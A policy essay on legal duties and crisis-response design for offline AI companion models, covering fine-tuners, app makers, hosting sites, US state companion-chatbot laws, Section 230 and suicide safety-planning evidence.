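Ember used less than one 370,000th of the threshold, even assuming the chip ran at full speed throughout, which doesn't happen in real training. To reach the threshold, Ember's maker would have had to run the same chip for about 14 years and spend roughly $750,000. If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²³ FLOP for a model of this class. Ember used less than one 12,000th of that figure.

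The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, they would mainly have to document the modification, follow a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. None of these duties requires a crisis test unless the original model was powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The threshold is based on the idea that a large amount of computing signals a significant change in what a model can do, but it is a poor measure of changes in temperament. opus-research's first attempt at Ember produced a bland support bot. The makers then switched to a larger base model and raised the share of character conversations in the training data from 2% to 38%, and they credit the second change with fixing the personality. The whole effort used about 4,000 conversations.

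The threshold may not protect a fine-tuner from lawsuits either, because the guidelines are not binding and interpret only the AI Act. A $2 modification could still be substantial under the Product Liability Directive.

### Unpaid, anonymous and far away

Negligence law doesn't generally excuse people because they work for free. The federal Volunteer Protection Act covers people who volunteer for a non-profit or government body, but not someone who uploads models alone. Good Samaritan laws mostly protect people who give aid in an emergency, and publishing a companion months earlier doesn't count as emergency aid.

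Still, what counts as reasonable care depends partly on a volunteer's circumstances. A court can expect a hobbyist to run a free test and read the replies, but not to hire a panel of clinicians. It can expect more from someone who claims expertise. The maker of *Therapy-9B*, trained on 4,897 counselling conversations, advertises "a structured clinical read before every reply" and promises that nothing the user says will leave the machine. Someone who encourages users to confide on those terms would struggle to argue that they should be judged as an amateur when a user is suicidal.

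Finding the volunteer may be harder than proving the claim. A family can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make the hosting site reveal the account's details, but many US courts first want evidence that the claim has merit. Those details may be only a disposable email address. If the fine-tuner lives abroad, posting a file on a public site may not be enough to give an American court power over them. Wherever the fine-tuner lives, a family that wins will collect little from a student with no savings.

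These problems limit what lawsuits can achieve, which is a reason to keep the duties easy enough that volunteers will carry them out without the threat of being sued. Official guidance could help. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that even voluntary guidance might influence how courts judge reasonable care. A page of instructions would give volunteers a clear standard to follow, and judges could compare their work against it.

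### Disclaimers and payments

Most models come with a licence under which the publisher accepts no liability. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face used permissive open-source licences. The most common of these, Apache 2.0 and MIT, provide the work "as is" and disclaim liability for damages.

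Such a disclaimer may not bind the man, because people can often download a public file without clicking to accept any terms. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts are sceptical of terms behind a link the user had no reason to notice. They are discussing restrictions on use, but the point applies equally to disclaimers. If the man's sister borrows his computer and confides in Mara, the licence can't bind her, because she never visited the download page.

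Even if the man agreed to a disclaimer, it wouldn't always protect the fine-tuner. Under the *Restatement*, a disclaimer doesn't defeat a product liability claim for personal injury caused by a new product, and the EU directive forbids sellers to exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. A clear waiver that the man knowingly accepted could defeat an ordinary US negligence claim, and in some states it could also bind his family. Such a waiver usually wouldn't hold if the fine-tuner was grossly negligent.

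The same weak assent makes it harder for developers to control fine-tuners. Only 21.2% of the models that Chae and colleagues studied had an acceptable use policy, and the researchers argue that a permissive licence makes one hard to enforce. But a fine-tuner who read a developer's warning against companion use would struggle to claim they didn't know of the danger.

A family has a stronger case against a hobbyist who takes money. An occasional donation probably doesn't put the hobbyist in the business of distributing products, but a monthly subscription for early access to new versions might, and strict liability could then apply. The subscription income would also pay for testing. European rules make a similar distinction. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on software security, doesn't treat donations as commercial if the developer doesn't intend to make a profit. The European Commission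 accepts optional paid support under the AI Act's open-source exemption, but not compulsory payment for access. Neither rule would settle a case under the liability directive, though a court might find them persuasive.

Hobbyists who start charging should also check their home insurance. Many American policies cover accidental injury to others but exclude business activities, so charging a subscription could both increase the risk of a claim and remove the cover for it.

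### What publishers tell people now

Fine-tuners usually describe their work on a model card, the page that accompanies the download. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected 2,688 fine-tunes and add-ons derived from four small models. They filtered the cards by keyword, then had a language model judge whether each remaining card documented safety. Only 147 of the 2,688 (5.5%) did. Among 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, 324 (9.7%) did. Both figures overstate the attention paid to safety, because some of the "safety" notes say that the maker has removed the model's refusals.

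Safety documentation appears to be more common among popular models. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 they studied, although they used a different method and large companies published many of those models. The safety terms on the cards most often concerned information security, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A fine-tuner could read such a card and learn nothing about how the model responds to a suicidal user.

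Luna-II's publisher admits in *What Luna-II is like* that the model "will not reliably notice when someone should be talking to a human instead". This warning is excellent, and more specific than those most companies give. It also proves that the publisher, which rewarded the model during training for staying in character under pressure, knew about the danger.

Testing is less consistent. Ember's makers tried 40 prompts designed to push the model past its limits and published the failures, but they report no test of how it responds to a suicidal user. Text-Generator.io, which tuned *Gemma Roleplay v2*, describes its training in detail and passes on the base model's terms. Its recorded check used nine prompts to test general capability. The company makes "operators" responsible for moderation and other safeguards, but the operator of a model run at home may be the person in crisis.

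A small test can also encourage too much confidence. Featherless AI's *Kenko mental health llama 3 model* describes a model that passed 11 increasingly distressing questions and suggests using it as a first contact until further help is available. A model that failed 24% of such questions would still pass all 11 about one time in twenty. Featherless AI is more cautious about a different support model, saying that crisis intervention is out of scope and that users should turn to 988.

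### Duties a volunteer could carry

After training, a fine-tuner's most important duty is to repeat the crisis test expected of developers, running the same conversations on the base model and the new version. If about 300 independent conversations produce no serious failure, the fine-tuner can be reasonably confident that the failure rate on that test is below 1%. A home computer can generate that many conversations overnight, and another model can do the first round of grading. Someone who only compresses a model could run a smaller comparison, while a business selling a companion should have clinicians review the results.

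Fine-tuners should then describe what they changed and what the test showed, including the failures. If they ran no test, they should say so. They should also copy the base model's warnings onto their own page and, where the format allows, into the model file, because people often share the file without the page.

Models that perform badly, or that their makers have deliberately weakened, need a label saying they are unsuitable for people who may be suicidal. Publishers already label models for other purposes. sinhal tags the companion in *Sage-3b-4bit-NSFW-RP* "Not-For-All-Audiences" and adds several tags for adult content. These tags alert parents to sexual content but don't cover suicide. A label won't stop a determined user, and someone in despair may not consider themselves vulnerable, but app makers and hosting sites could use it to decide which models to recommend.

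Character authors need a shorter version of these duties. They should write the exception for a user in danger, test the character on a common model with a few suicidal messages, and say which model they used. An author who publishes a fantasy villain for a game could reasonably skip the test, but an author who offers a patient girlfriend for emotional support should not.

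## Assigning duties to app makers and distributors

A fine-tuner's warning helps only if someone shows it to the user, usually the app maker or the site that hosts the file. App makers may also have duties under new state laws on companion chatbots. MultiState's mid-2026 overview, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, names eleven states with such laws and reports that all of them require crisis referrals.

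These laws generally place duties on an "operator", and much of their detail is written for a company with servers and user accounts. But the state definitions discussed below can cover a program that runs offline because, unlike the definition in Canada's bill, none of them requires an internet connection.

### California's two definitions of an operator

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Such a platform is "a platform that allows a user to engage with companion chatbots". A companion chatbot is an AI system with a natural language interface that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions.

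That leaves the word "platform" undefined. An app maker could argue that it means an online service. The better reading includes programs on the user's own device, because another section requires operators to display a warning about minors "on the application, the browser, or any other format".

California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. The definition no longer refers to a platform.

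| Supplier | Operator under SB 243? | Operator under SB 1119? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid offline app with a built-in companion | Probably | Yes |
| Free chat program that comes without a model | Arguable, more likely if it has features for companions | Doubtful, unless it also offers companions to download |
| Model-hosting site | Not for downloads alone | Probably not |
| Developer of a base model | No | No |

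Duties are easy to assign for a paid app. Its maker would have the same duties under either law if the app were free.

The man's free chat program is much harder to classify. He combined it with a separate model and character himself, so the program's maker can say that nobody else made a companion chatbot available to him. SB 243 is a greater risk for this maker because its definition refers to allowing someone to engage with a companion, which a program can do without containing one. Read literally, that definition would also include a web browser. A sensible limit would be to cover only programs with features meant for companionship, such as a character gallery or a memory that lasts between sessions, and to exclude a plain program that people mostly use for coding.

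A hosting site that only supplies files offers no interface, and a base model has neither an interface nor memory of earlier conversations. An operator could make either one part of its product. But a hosting site that lets visitors chat with companion characters in the browser is running a platform like any other.

SB 1119 covers users under 18, while SB 243 requires a crisis protocol for users of every age, so SB 243 is the law that matters for the man. An operator that excludes minors has to do little more under SB 1119 than check ages and explain how it does so. SB 1119 leaves the crisis protocol in place but deletes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, and most new California laws take effect on 1 January. Minors therefore appear to lose those protections six months before SB 1119's own protections begin.

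### Which duties an offline app can meet

| Duty in California | Can an app maker meet it without seeing conversations? |
|---|---|
| Tell users that the companion isn't human, if they might think it is | Yes |
| Keep a protocol against suicide content and refer users to a crisis service (SB 243) | Yes, if the program does this on the device |
| Publish the protocol (SB 243) | Yes |
| Report the number of referrals each year (SB 243) | No, unless each copy sends back a count |
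| Establish whether the user is a child (SB 1119) | Yes |
| Assess and reduce risks to children before release (SB 1119) | Yes |
| Limit a child's hours and switch off long-term memory (SB 1119) | Yes, through default settings |
| Respond to an imminent risk to a child (SB 1119) | Yes, by offering a direct connection to a crisis line |
| Notify a parent after a serious incident (SB 1119) | Only if it learns of the incident and can reach a parent |
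| Preserve records of dangerous conversations (SB 1119) | Only records it already holds |

If an operator determines that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, SB 1119 gives it two options. It can notify a parent whose account it has linked to the child's, or it can give the child streamlined access to a crisis line, including through the child's own device. Because either option is enough, an offline phone app can use the second by providing a call button.

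An earlier draft would have been much harder for such apps to comply with, because a disconnected program can't send the parental notice it required. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the June version required an operator to notify the parent of a child with a linked account within 12 hours. The committee's summary lists no alternative.

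The final wording still has a weakness because the duty begins when "the operator determines" that there is a threat, and the maker of an offline app can't make that determination about a conversation it never receives. A court might or might not treat the program's own detection as the operator's determination. App makers can avoid this dispute by having the program offer the connection whenever it detects a serious risk.

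SB 1119's duties after a child is harmed depend more clearly on what the operator knows. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations must tell a parent if practicable, and must keep the relevant records for at least three years. The maker of an offline app would usually hear about a death from the family, who may already have the only record, so its most useful step would be to ask them not to wipe the device.

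The annual count of referrals is the requirement that fits offline apps worst. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. An app could keep a local tally and invite users to send it, but the total would leave out everyone who declined or never reconnected. The maker should report that it doesn't know the number and explain why. A private lawsuit over the missing count is unlikely, because SB 243 lets people sue only if a violation injured them, and a missing count will rarely injure anyone.

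The count isn't very informative even for a hosted companion, because a high number could mean many users in crisis, a sensitive detector or many false alarms. California could instead let offline operators report how often their program recognised a crisis in a standard set of test messages. That figure would be a better measure of safety and would require no data from users.

SB 1119 lets an operator either determine which users are children or give every user the protections meant for children. A romance app can't realistically choose the second option, because those protections include reasonable measures to stop the companion from simulating romantic interest or encouraging users to rely on it for emotional support. A separate California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires operating systems and app stores to supply an age range when someone downloads and opens an app. The app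 can use that signal without sending any of the conversation off the device.

Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under SB 1119, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue for damages. Both laws leave ordinary negligence claims intact. A violation could help such a claim, since California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

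Small companies avoid the costliest duty, because operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no independent audit before 2032.

### Other states and Congress

Oregon's law covers offline programs most clearly. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines a platform as a website, application "or other combination of software and hardware" that allows or facilitates the operation of an AI companion. A free chat program with a character gallery fits that definition. Read literally, the definition also covers the laptop the program runs on, but a court would probably not treat an ordinary shop that sells laptops as an operator.

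Oregon defines a companion more narrowly. The system must be designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions on emotional subjects and sustaining a personal dialogue. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, contrasts this with the definitions in California and Washington, which depend on a system's capabilities and may therefore cover general assistants. Mara would probably qualify in Oregon if her character description includes instructions to ask how the user slept and whether he is lonely, but a character that only answers questions might not.

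Oregon also requires operators to decide in advance, using clinical best practice, what the companion does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the first referral. Gluck notes that the law doesn't define this further intervention, which will make compliance uncertain. Still, the requirement addresses the problem of companions that repeat one paragraph and then withdraw. The referral must include a hyperlink to 988, but the link is useless on a disconnected computer, so an offline app should also display the number prominently.

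The definition in the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) originally covered anyone who "makes available, develops, or controls access to" a companion. It exempted underlying general-purpose models unless someone offered them as companions or they behaved like companions. The enacted text, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), contains neither the word "develops" nor the exemption. A developer can argue that lawmakers meant to leave developers out, and a family can answer that lawmakers deliberately removed the developers' protection. The developer has the better argument if it only trained the model, because the final definition does not mention training or development.

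Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state will enforce it through its Consumer Protection Act. Gluck calls this a "backdoor" to private lawsuits. But private claims under that act cover injury to business or property, not personal injury, which limits its use for a bereaved family. The family could still use a violation as evidence in a negligence case.

New York's existing law, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), forbids operators from providing a companion unless it "contains" a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts. That wording suits offline software well, since the software must already contain whatever it needs in a crisis. The law firm Manatt's guide, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, notes that operators include both a companion's developer and those who provide it to users.

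A second New York law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18. The features listed in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) include promoting suicide, claiming a personal relationship with the user and encouraging the user not to seek help. The law applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses through a natural language interface, not only to companions.

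An operator that offers any of these features must first check that the user is an adult, without relying only on the user's word. It must offer more than one way to check, including one that doesn't rely on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). An offline app could check age once, at installation, and then delete the information. The law also voids contract terms that waive liability for violations or shift it to someone else, so an app maker couldn't rely on an "as is" licence if the state's attorney general sought the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation.

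The laws enacted in California, Oregon and Washington do not exempt open-source software, and neither does New York's new law. A volunteer who gives away a companion app can therefore have nearly the same duties as a company, whereas the EU's product liability rules would usually exempt that volunteer. Legislators could reasonably excuse unpaid app makers from annual reports. Excusing them from the crisis protocol would be harder to justify, because a basic version costs little and users are no safer when an app is free.

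Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a bill that would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. An amendment published by the committee defines a chatbot as an online service "or software application", which would include an offline program. Another version of the bill, from the U.S. Congress, applies to anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot. The ban would not protect the man, because he is an adult.

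### When a seller knows how people use a product

A hosting site or app store that falls outside these laws may still owe a duty under general law. In many states, a shop that sells a defective product is strictly liable along with its manufacturer, while other states protect sellers who did nothing wrong. Washington mostly holds sellers liable only for their own negligence, broken promises or deliberate deception. But a seller there can take on the manufacturer's liability if nobody can sue the manufacturer or collect from it. That rule could apply to a store that sells a companion made by an anonymous hobbyist.

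The most relevant recent decisions concern Amazon. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide using a product they had bought on its website. Their families allege that Amazon had known since 2018 that customers were using the product this way but kept selling it, and that its website recommended other items that could assist a suicide. They also allege that Amazon deleted reviews in which bereaved relatives warned other customers.

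A Washington appeals court ordered the dismissal of the families' claims under an old rule that suicide is usually a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in February. Whitener (2026) wrote for the majority in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care and that the suicides did not defeat the claims as a matter of law. A jury must decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of the sales. Amazon can still dispute the facts and argue that the customers misused the product.

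Three weeks later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a similar suit by two more families in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). The court said that Washington law does not require the families to prove that the product was defective. The decision is not binding precedent, and the judges expressed no view on whether the families would win.

These rulings would help the man's family because they reject the argument that a user's suicide automatically frees the supplier of responsibility. They also allow the family to sue a careless seller without proving a defect, which is useful when experts can't agree on what a defective language model is. The family would still have to show that a downloaded model counts as a product under Washington's statute and that the site is in the business of selling products. A site that charges nothing may not be in that business. If the statute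 doesn't apply, the family could rely on Washington's ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm from what they do.

The comparison is weakest on what the company knew. The families say Amazon received repeated warnings about one identifiable product, but the operator of a site with a vast number of models may have received none about the model the man used. The operator will also point out that most people who download role-play models come to no harm. A family could respond with evidence of what the operator did know. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, argued that Amazon's extensive customer data gave it insight into how customers were likely to use products. A hosting site's operator has some data of this kind, such as searches and download counts, but the maker of an offline app may have none.

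Whether a distributor promotes a product could matter as much as what it knows about it. In a concurring opinion in *Scott*, Justice González wrote that algorithms "are not neutral" and compared Amazon's recommendations to a shop arranging products together on a shelf. By that reasoning, a site that recommends a possessive girlfriend character to visitors who search for help with loneliness is promoting the character as well as storing its file.

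### Section 230

A hosting site will almost certainly invoke Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. Section 230 played a small part in the Amazon litigation, where the trial court in *McCarthy* held that it barred a claim based on Amazon's removal of customer reviews. The families did not challenge that ruling, and their claims over the sale of the product went ahead.

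The site would have a strong defence. A volunteer uploaded the model, and the family's complaint is that the site should have taken it down, which is a publisher's decision. The family could reply that the uploader never wrote the words that hurt the man, since the model generated them later on his own computer. That is a clever argument, but the site still only published someone else's file.

A site might keep this protection even after someone warns it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company even though a man had told it about false and damaging posts. A site that ignores a report about a dangerous model could therefore win a case that a physical shop, under *Scott*, might lose. This difference is hard to defend as policy, because a site can remove a file far more easily than a shop can recall a product.

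The protection covers other people's content, not everything a site does. A site is more exposed if it:

- runs the model itself and lets visitors chat with it
- adds its own label calling a model safe for emotional support
- compresses or alters the file before offering it
- recommends the model, though courts disagree about recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one federal appeals court treated an algorithm's choices as the company's own speech.

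A claim that the site failed to warn its users may also survive. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held only that Section 230 did not bar such a claim against a networking site for models. The site allegedly knew from an outside source that two men were using it to find victims. A hosting site that learns about a dangerous companion from a bereaved family could face the same argument.

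Section 230 protects app makers much less because they wrote the program. The Ninth Circuit held in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) that the law did not protect Snap from a claim that it had negligently designed a Snapchat feature. The law might protect an app maker from claims over a character that a stranger uploaded to its gallery, but not from claims that it left out a crisis response.

Notice matters more under European law, because a host can lose its protection from liability under the Digital Services Act if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly. A model that answers a suicidal user badly isn't necessarily illegal, so this rule may not apply. The new Product Liability Directive is more useful to a family. It can make a commercial distributor liable for a defective product if no responsible business in the EU can be identified and the distributor does not name one, or its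 own supplier, within a month of being asked.

### App stores and hosting sites as private regulators

Distributors also set their own rules. Apple and Google review apps before listing them and assign age ratings based largely on what the app maker tells them. Google Play requires AI chatbot apps to let users report offensive replies without leaving the app. An offline app can include a report button, but it can't send the report until the user reconnects.

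These reviews work best for an app with a built-in companion. If the user adds the model later, the reviewer may approve the program without seeing the model or character the user will talk to. Many programs for running models on a computer never reach a reviewer, because people download them directly from the maker's website.

Hosting sites typically check less before publication, but they already have useful tools. On Hugging Face, a publisher can "gate" a model so that people must log in and accept conditions before downloading it. Gating, like tagging adult content, is mostly up to the publisher.

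A distributor's own rules don't automatically create a legal duty, and a court should be wary of punishing a company for having a stricter policy than its rivals. But a distributor's failure to follow its own rules can be evidence of carelessness, as the school's policy on suicide counted against it in *Eisel*. For example, a site that promises to remove models that encourage self-harm would have trouble justifying a failure to read reports about them.

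### Dividing the work between the program and the site

The app maker should carry the main duty to respond in a crisis, since its code handles the message whichever model or character the man has loaded. If the safeguard is part of the program, he can replace Mara with another character without losing it. The safeguard should be on by default, and the program should tell him before the first conversation which kinds of help it can offer offline. A volunteer who writes only the engine, which other people build into their own programs, needs to do much less, because users may never interact with the engine directly.

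A distributor can influence which models people find, although it can't respond to their conversations. It could start by requiring crisis-test results for any model that its publisher describes as a companion, a role-play model or a source of emotional support. A volunteer who hasn't run a test could select "not tested" in seconds, so the requirement would keep nobody from publishing. Some publishers would avoid the requirement by leaving the word "companion" out of the description. The distributor can limit this by testing its most popular role-play models itself, which would also expose invented results.

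The site should then show the results as a label in its search listings, not just at the bottom of a long page, and publish them in a form that chat programs can display. It should not recommend models that have done badly, or that nobody has tested, to people seeking emotional support.

A site should probably require a login and an age check for romantic companions, but a determined teenager will find a copy elsewhere. The check also creates a record linking an adult to an intimate download. A site can reduce that privacy risk by deleting the documents used for the check and keeping only the result.

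Acting on notice is the duty that *Scott* supports best. Suppose a mother reports that a companion model told her son nobody would miss him, and attaches the chat log. A reasonable site would:

1. Save the exact version of the file and its download page.
2. Send similar messages to the model and see whether it fails again.
3. Add a warning and stop recommending the model if it does.
4. Ask the publisher for a corrected version, and remove the model if the failure is serious and no correction arrives.
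5. Notify the accounts that downloaded it.

Removal comes late on this list because it doesn't help people who already have the file. The last step, emailing a warning, could reach some of them. Often only the site can do this, because it may have the email addresses of people who were logged in when they downloaded the file. If the man had downloaded Mara's model from his own account, the site could email him a warning without knowing what he had told her.

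## Building and checking a crisis response that works offline

A warning email might reach the man weeks after he downloaded Mara's model. On the night he tells her that he wants to die, only the software already on his computer can respond, so its makers have to settle beforehand what it will do. A sound response would run in this order:

1. The program notices that he may be in danger.
2. The companion stops playing Mara.
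3. It asks him directly whether he is thinking about suicide.
4. It keeps talking with him, whatever he answers.
5. The screen offers a crisis line that he can call with one tap.
6. The program opens a safety plan that he wrote on a better day.
7. If the device has a connection, the program offers to contact a person he chose in advance.

### Noticing the danger and asking about it

The conversational model or a separate classifier that scores the user's messages may detect the danger, and the two miss different cases. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 conversations with Ash. Clinicians confirmed 80 about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. An offline app still needs its own classifier, because the user may have loaded a model that misses most signs of danger.

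Danger can also build up over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk that the system keeps for a limited time. After this and related changes, safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations improved by 39% in the company's own tests. An offline app could keep a similar note on the device, provided the user can read and delete it.

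The app is mostly responsible for stopping the role-play. It can replace the description of Mara, the companion character, in the model's prompt with clinicians' guidance. The next reply should tell the user plainly that he is talking to a program and that nobody else can see the conversation, which also stops the character from promising that help is on its way. He should be able to return to Mara afterwards, because he would learn not to mention suicide if doing so meant losing her for good.

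The next step is to ask the user directly about suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes QPR (question, persuade, refer), a method that trains ordinary people to ask someone whether they are thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan. Small models often avoid the subject. Goel and colleagues tested Phi-4-mini on a set of Reddit posts that included every one it had refused to answer, and it named the risk of suicide or self-harm in only about half its replies. When it was also given the clinicians' guidance and a label identifying the post as suicidal, it named the risk in every reply.

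A direct question about suicide also lets the user correct a misunderstanding, for instance by saying he was quoting a song. But many people who later die by suicide deny suicidal thoughts when asked, so after a "no" the companion should stop asking but keep the crisis number on the screen.

The companion's next reply should depend on how serious the situation seems. The clinicians' guidance has three levels. At the highest, the reply focuses on immediate safety, crisis services and people the user trusts. At the middle level, it acknowledges the user's pain and checks on their safety. At the lowest, it offers sympathetic conversation without escalating to a crisis response unnecessarily. The companion should refuse to give information about methods at every level, but it can still continue the conversation.

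Even with good guidance in place, Phi-4-mini still refused or deflected about a fifth of the time on posts from two other collections. These posts were again chosen to include every post it had refused earlier. The app therefore needs a fixed crisis screen that appears whatever the model writes.

### A number that still works

The app should supply the crisis number, never the model, which may give a wrong number or make up a service. When Goel and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B that posts from X concerned self-harm, the share of its replies with inaccurate information, including unreliable sources of support, rose from 13.6% to 63.2%.

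A phone app can open the dialler with the number filled in, which works without internet access if the phone has a mobile signal. A desktop program can display a code for the man to scan with his phone.

Stored numbers also go out of date. The US lifeline's old ten-digit number still connects, but some services have closed. In July 2025, the government ended the option that let young LGBTQ callers press 3 for specialist counsellors, and an offline app written the year before would have kept recommending it. A stored number also may not work where a user is travelling.

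The app should store crisis line numbers by country, with the date somebody last checked them, and refresh the list on a fixed schedule when it is online. If it refreshed the list only during a crisis, the request could reveal the crisis to whoever runs the server. After a year without a refresh, the app should warn the user that the number may have changed and also show the local emergency number.

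### The safety plan and the evidence for it

Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan. The best-known plan, designed by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, is a short document that a patient writes with a trained practitioner. *The effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and experiences of interventions to reduce suicidality*, a review of suicide prevention for autistic people, gives its parts in order:

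1. Warning signs that a crisis is starting
2. Things the person can do alone to cope
3. People and places that offer company or distraction
4. Family members or friends who may help
5. Professionals and services to contact
6. Ways to keep the surroundings safe

He can start with something that needs nobody else and work down the list. A crisis line is one entry under the fifth heading.

Supporters usually cite a result from emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Patients who made a plan and received follow-up calls were half as likely as others to show suicidal behaviour over six months, according to *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals*, an Irish study of health apps. They were also more than twice as likely to engage with mental health services. The comparison is uncertain because nobody assigned patients at random. The researchers compared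 1,186 patients at five departments with 454 at four others that they picked afterwards, according to a summary from NEJM. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls, which averaged 3.7 per patient.

The evidence from randomised trials is less clear. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* reports 1.06 attempts per person-year among people who made plans and 2.35 among those who did not, but attempts were a secondary outcome. The time to a first suicidal event also hardly differed, so planning may have reduced repeated attempts more than it prevented first ones.

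In *Group-Based Suicide Safety Planning and Skills Training for Veterans*, 21.8% of the veterans in planning groups showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 27.4% of those in usual care, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was wider for actual attempts, at 14.9% in the planning groups and 26.4% in usual care, but the researchers ran that survival analysis only after seeing the data. There is even less evidence for younger people. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* found ten studies. Only five had results that could be pooled, and none of those five analysed more than 250 participants.

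Safety planning probably helps, particularly when someone keeps in touch with the person afterwards. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a 2026 review, found stronger results for plans combined with calls or coordinated care than for plans alone. An offline companion provides neither a practitioner nor someone to make the calls. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* describes a pilot trial of a phone app, but its participants attend mental health services, so the trial won't show what happens when someone writes a plan alone.

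The app should still let the user store a safety plan, because storing one takes almost no resources. It could invite users to copy in a plan made with a clinician, or to draft one while calm and show it to someone they trust. The plan should have its own button, so the user can open it even if the model has crashed. The app could also schedule a check-in on the device for the next day, though a reminder is a poor substitute for a phone call.

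### Someone the user chose in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) shows how a hosted service can involve a friend. An adult user names another adult, who must accept the role within a week. When software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Before any notice goes out, trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and receives no part of the chat.

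The feature helps only people who find it before they need it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes a new user whom the app never told about the feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously suicidal often believe they are a burden and may not accept a chatbot's suggestion to name anyone. Alerts can also fail even after everyone has signed up. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) covers a report of such failures in the Los Angeles Times.

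An offline app should ask for an emergency contact during installation, when users are more likely to be thinking clearly, and let them skip the question. No staff can check whether the app has mistakenly detected a crisis, so it should draft a short text message and let the user decide whether to send it. This spares the contact false alarms, but it doesn't help someone who is too ill to press send or doesn't want to be stopped. Users could choose beforehand to have messages sent automatically, with time to cancel each one.

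| Part of the response | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing risk | Weights and app | Each catches people the other misses |
| Leaving the role, asking, staying | Weights, with guidance from the app | The model writes the replies |
| Crisis number and call button | App, with numbers from the operating system if possible | System updates continue after a volunteer abandons an app |
| Safety plan | App | It must open without the model |
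| Message to a chosen person | App drafts it, operating system sends it | Phones already hold contacts and send texts |

Apple, Google and Microsoft could each maintain a single list of crisis numbers for all apps on their systems to use, without reading anyone's conversations.

### Why most alerts are false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that the figure might change as its methods improved, but it seems not to have published a newer one, and NPR still used it in September 2026.

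Suppose an offline app has 100,000 weekly users and the same proportion, 150 people, show such signs. Its detector flags 90% of them (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (99% specificity).

| | Shows signs of planning | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | About 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 15 | About 98,850 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 |

Only 135 of roughly 1,135 alerts are correct, or about 12%. The detector is wrong about a small share of people, but it screens so many that false alerts outnumber correct ones.

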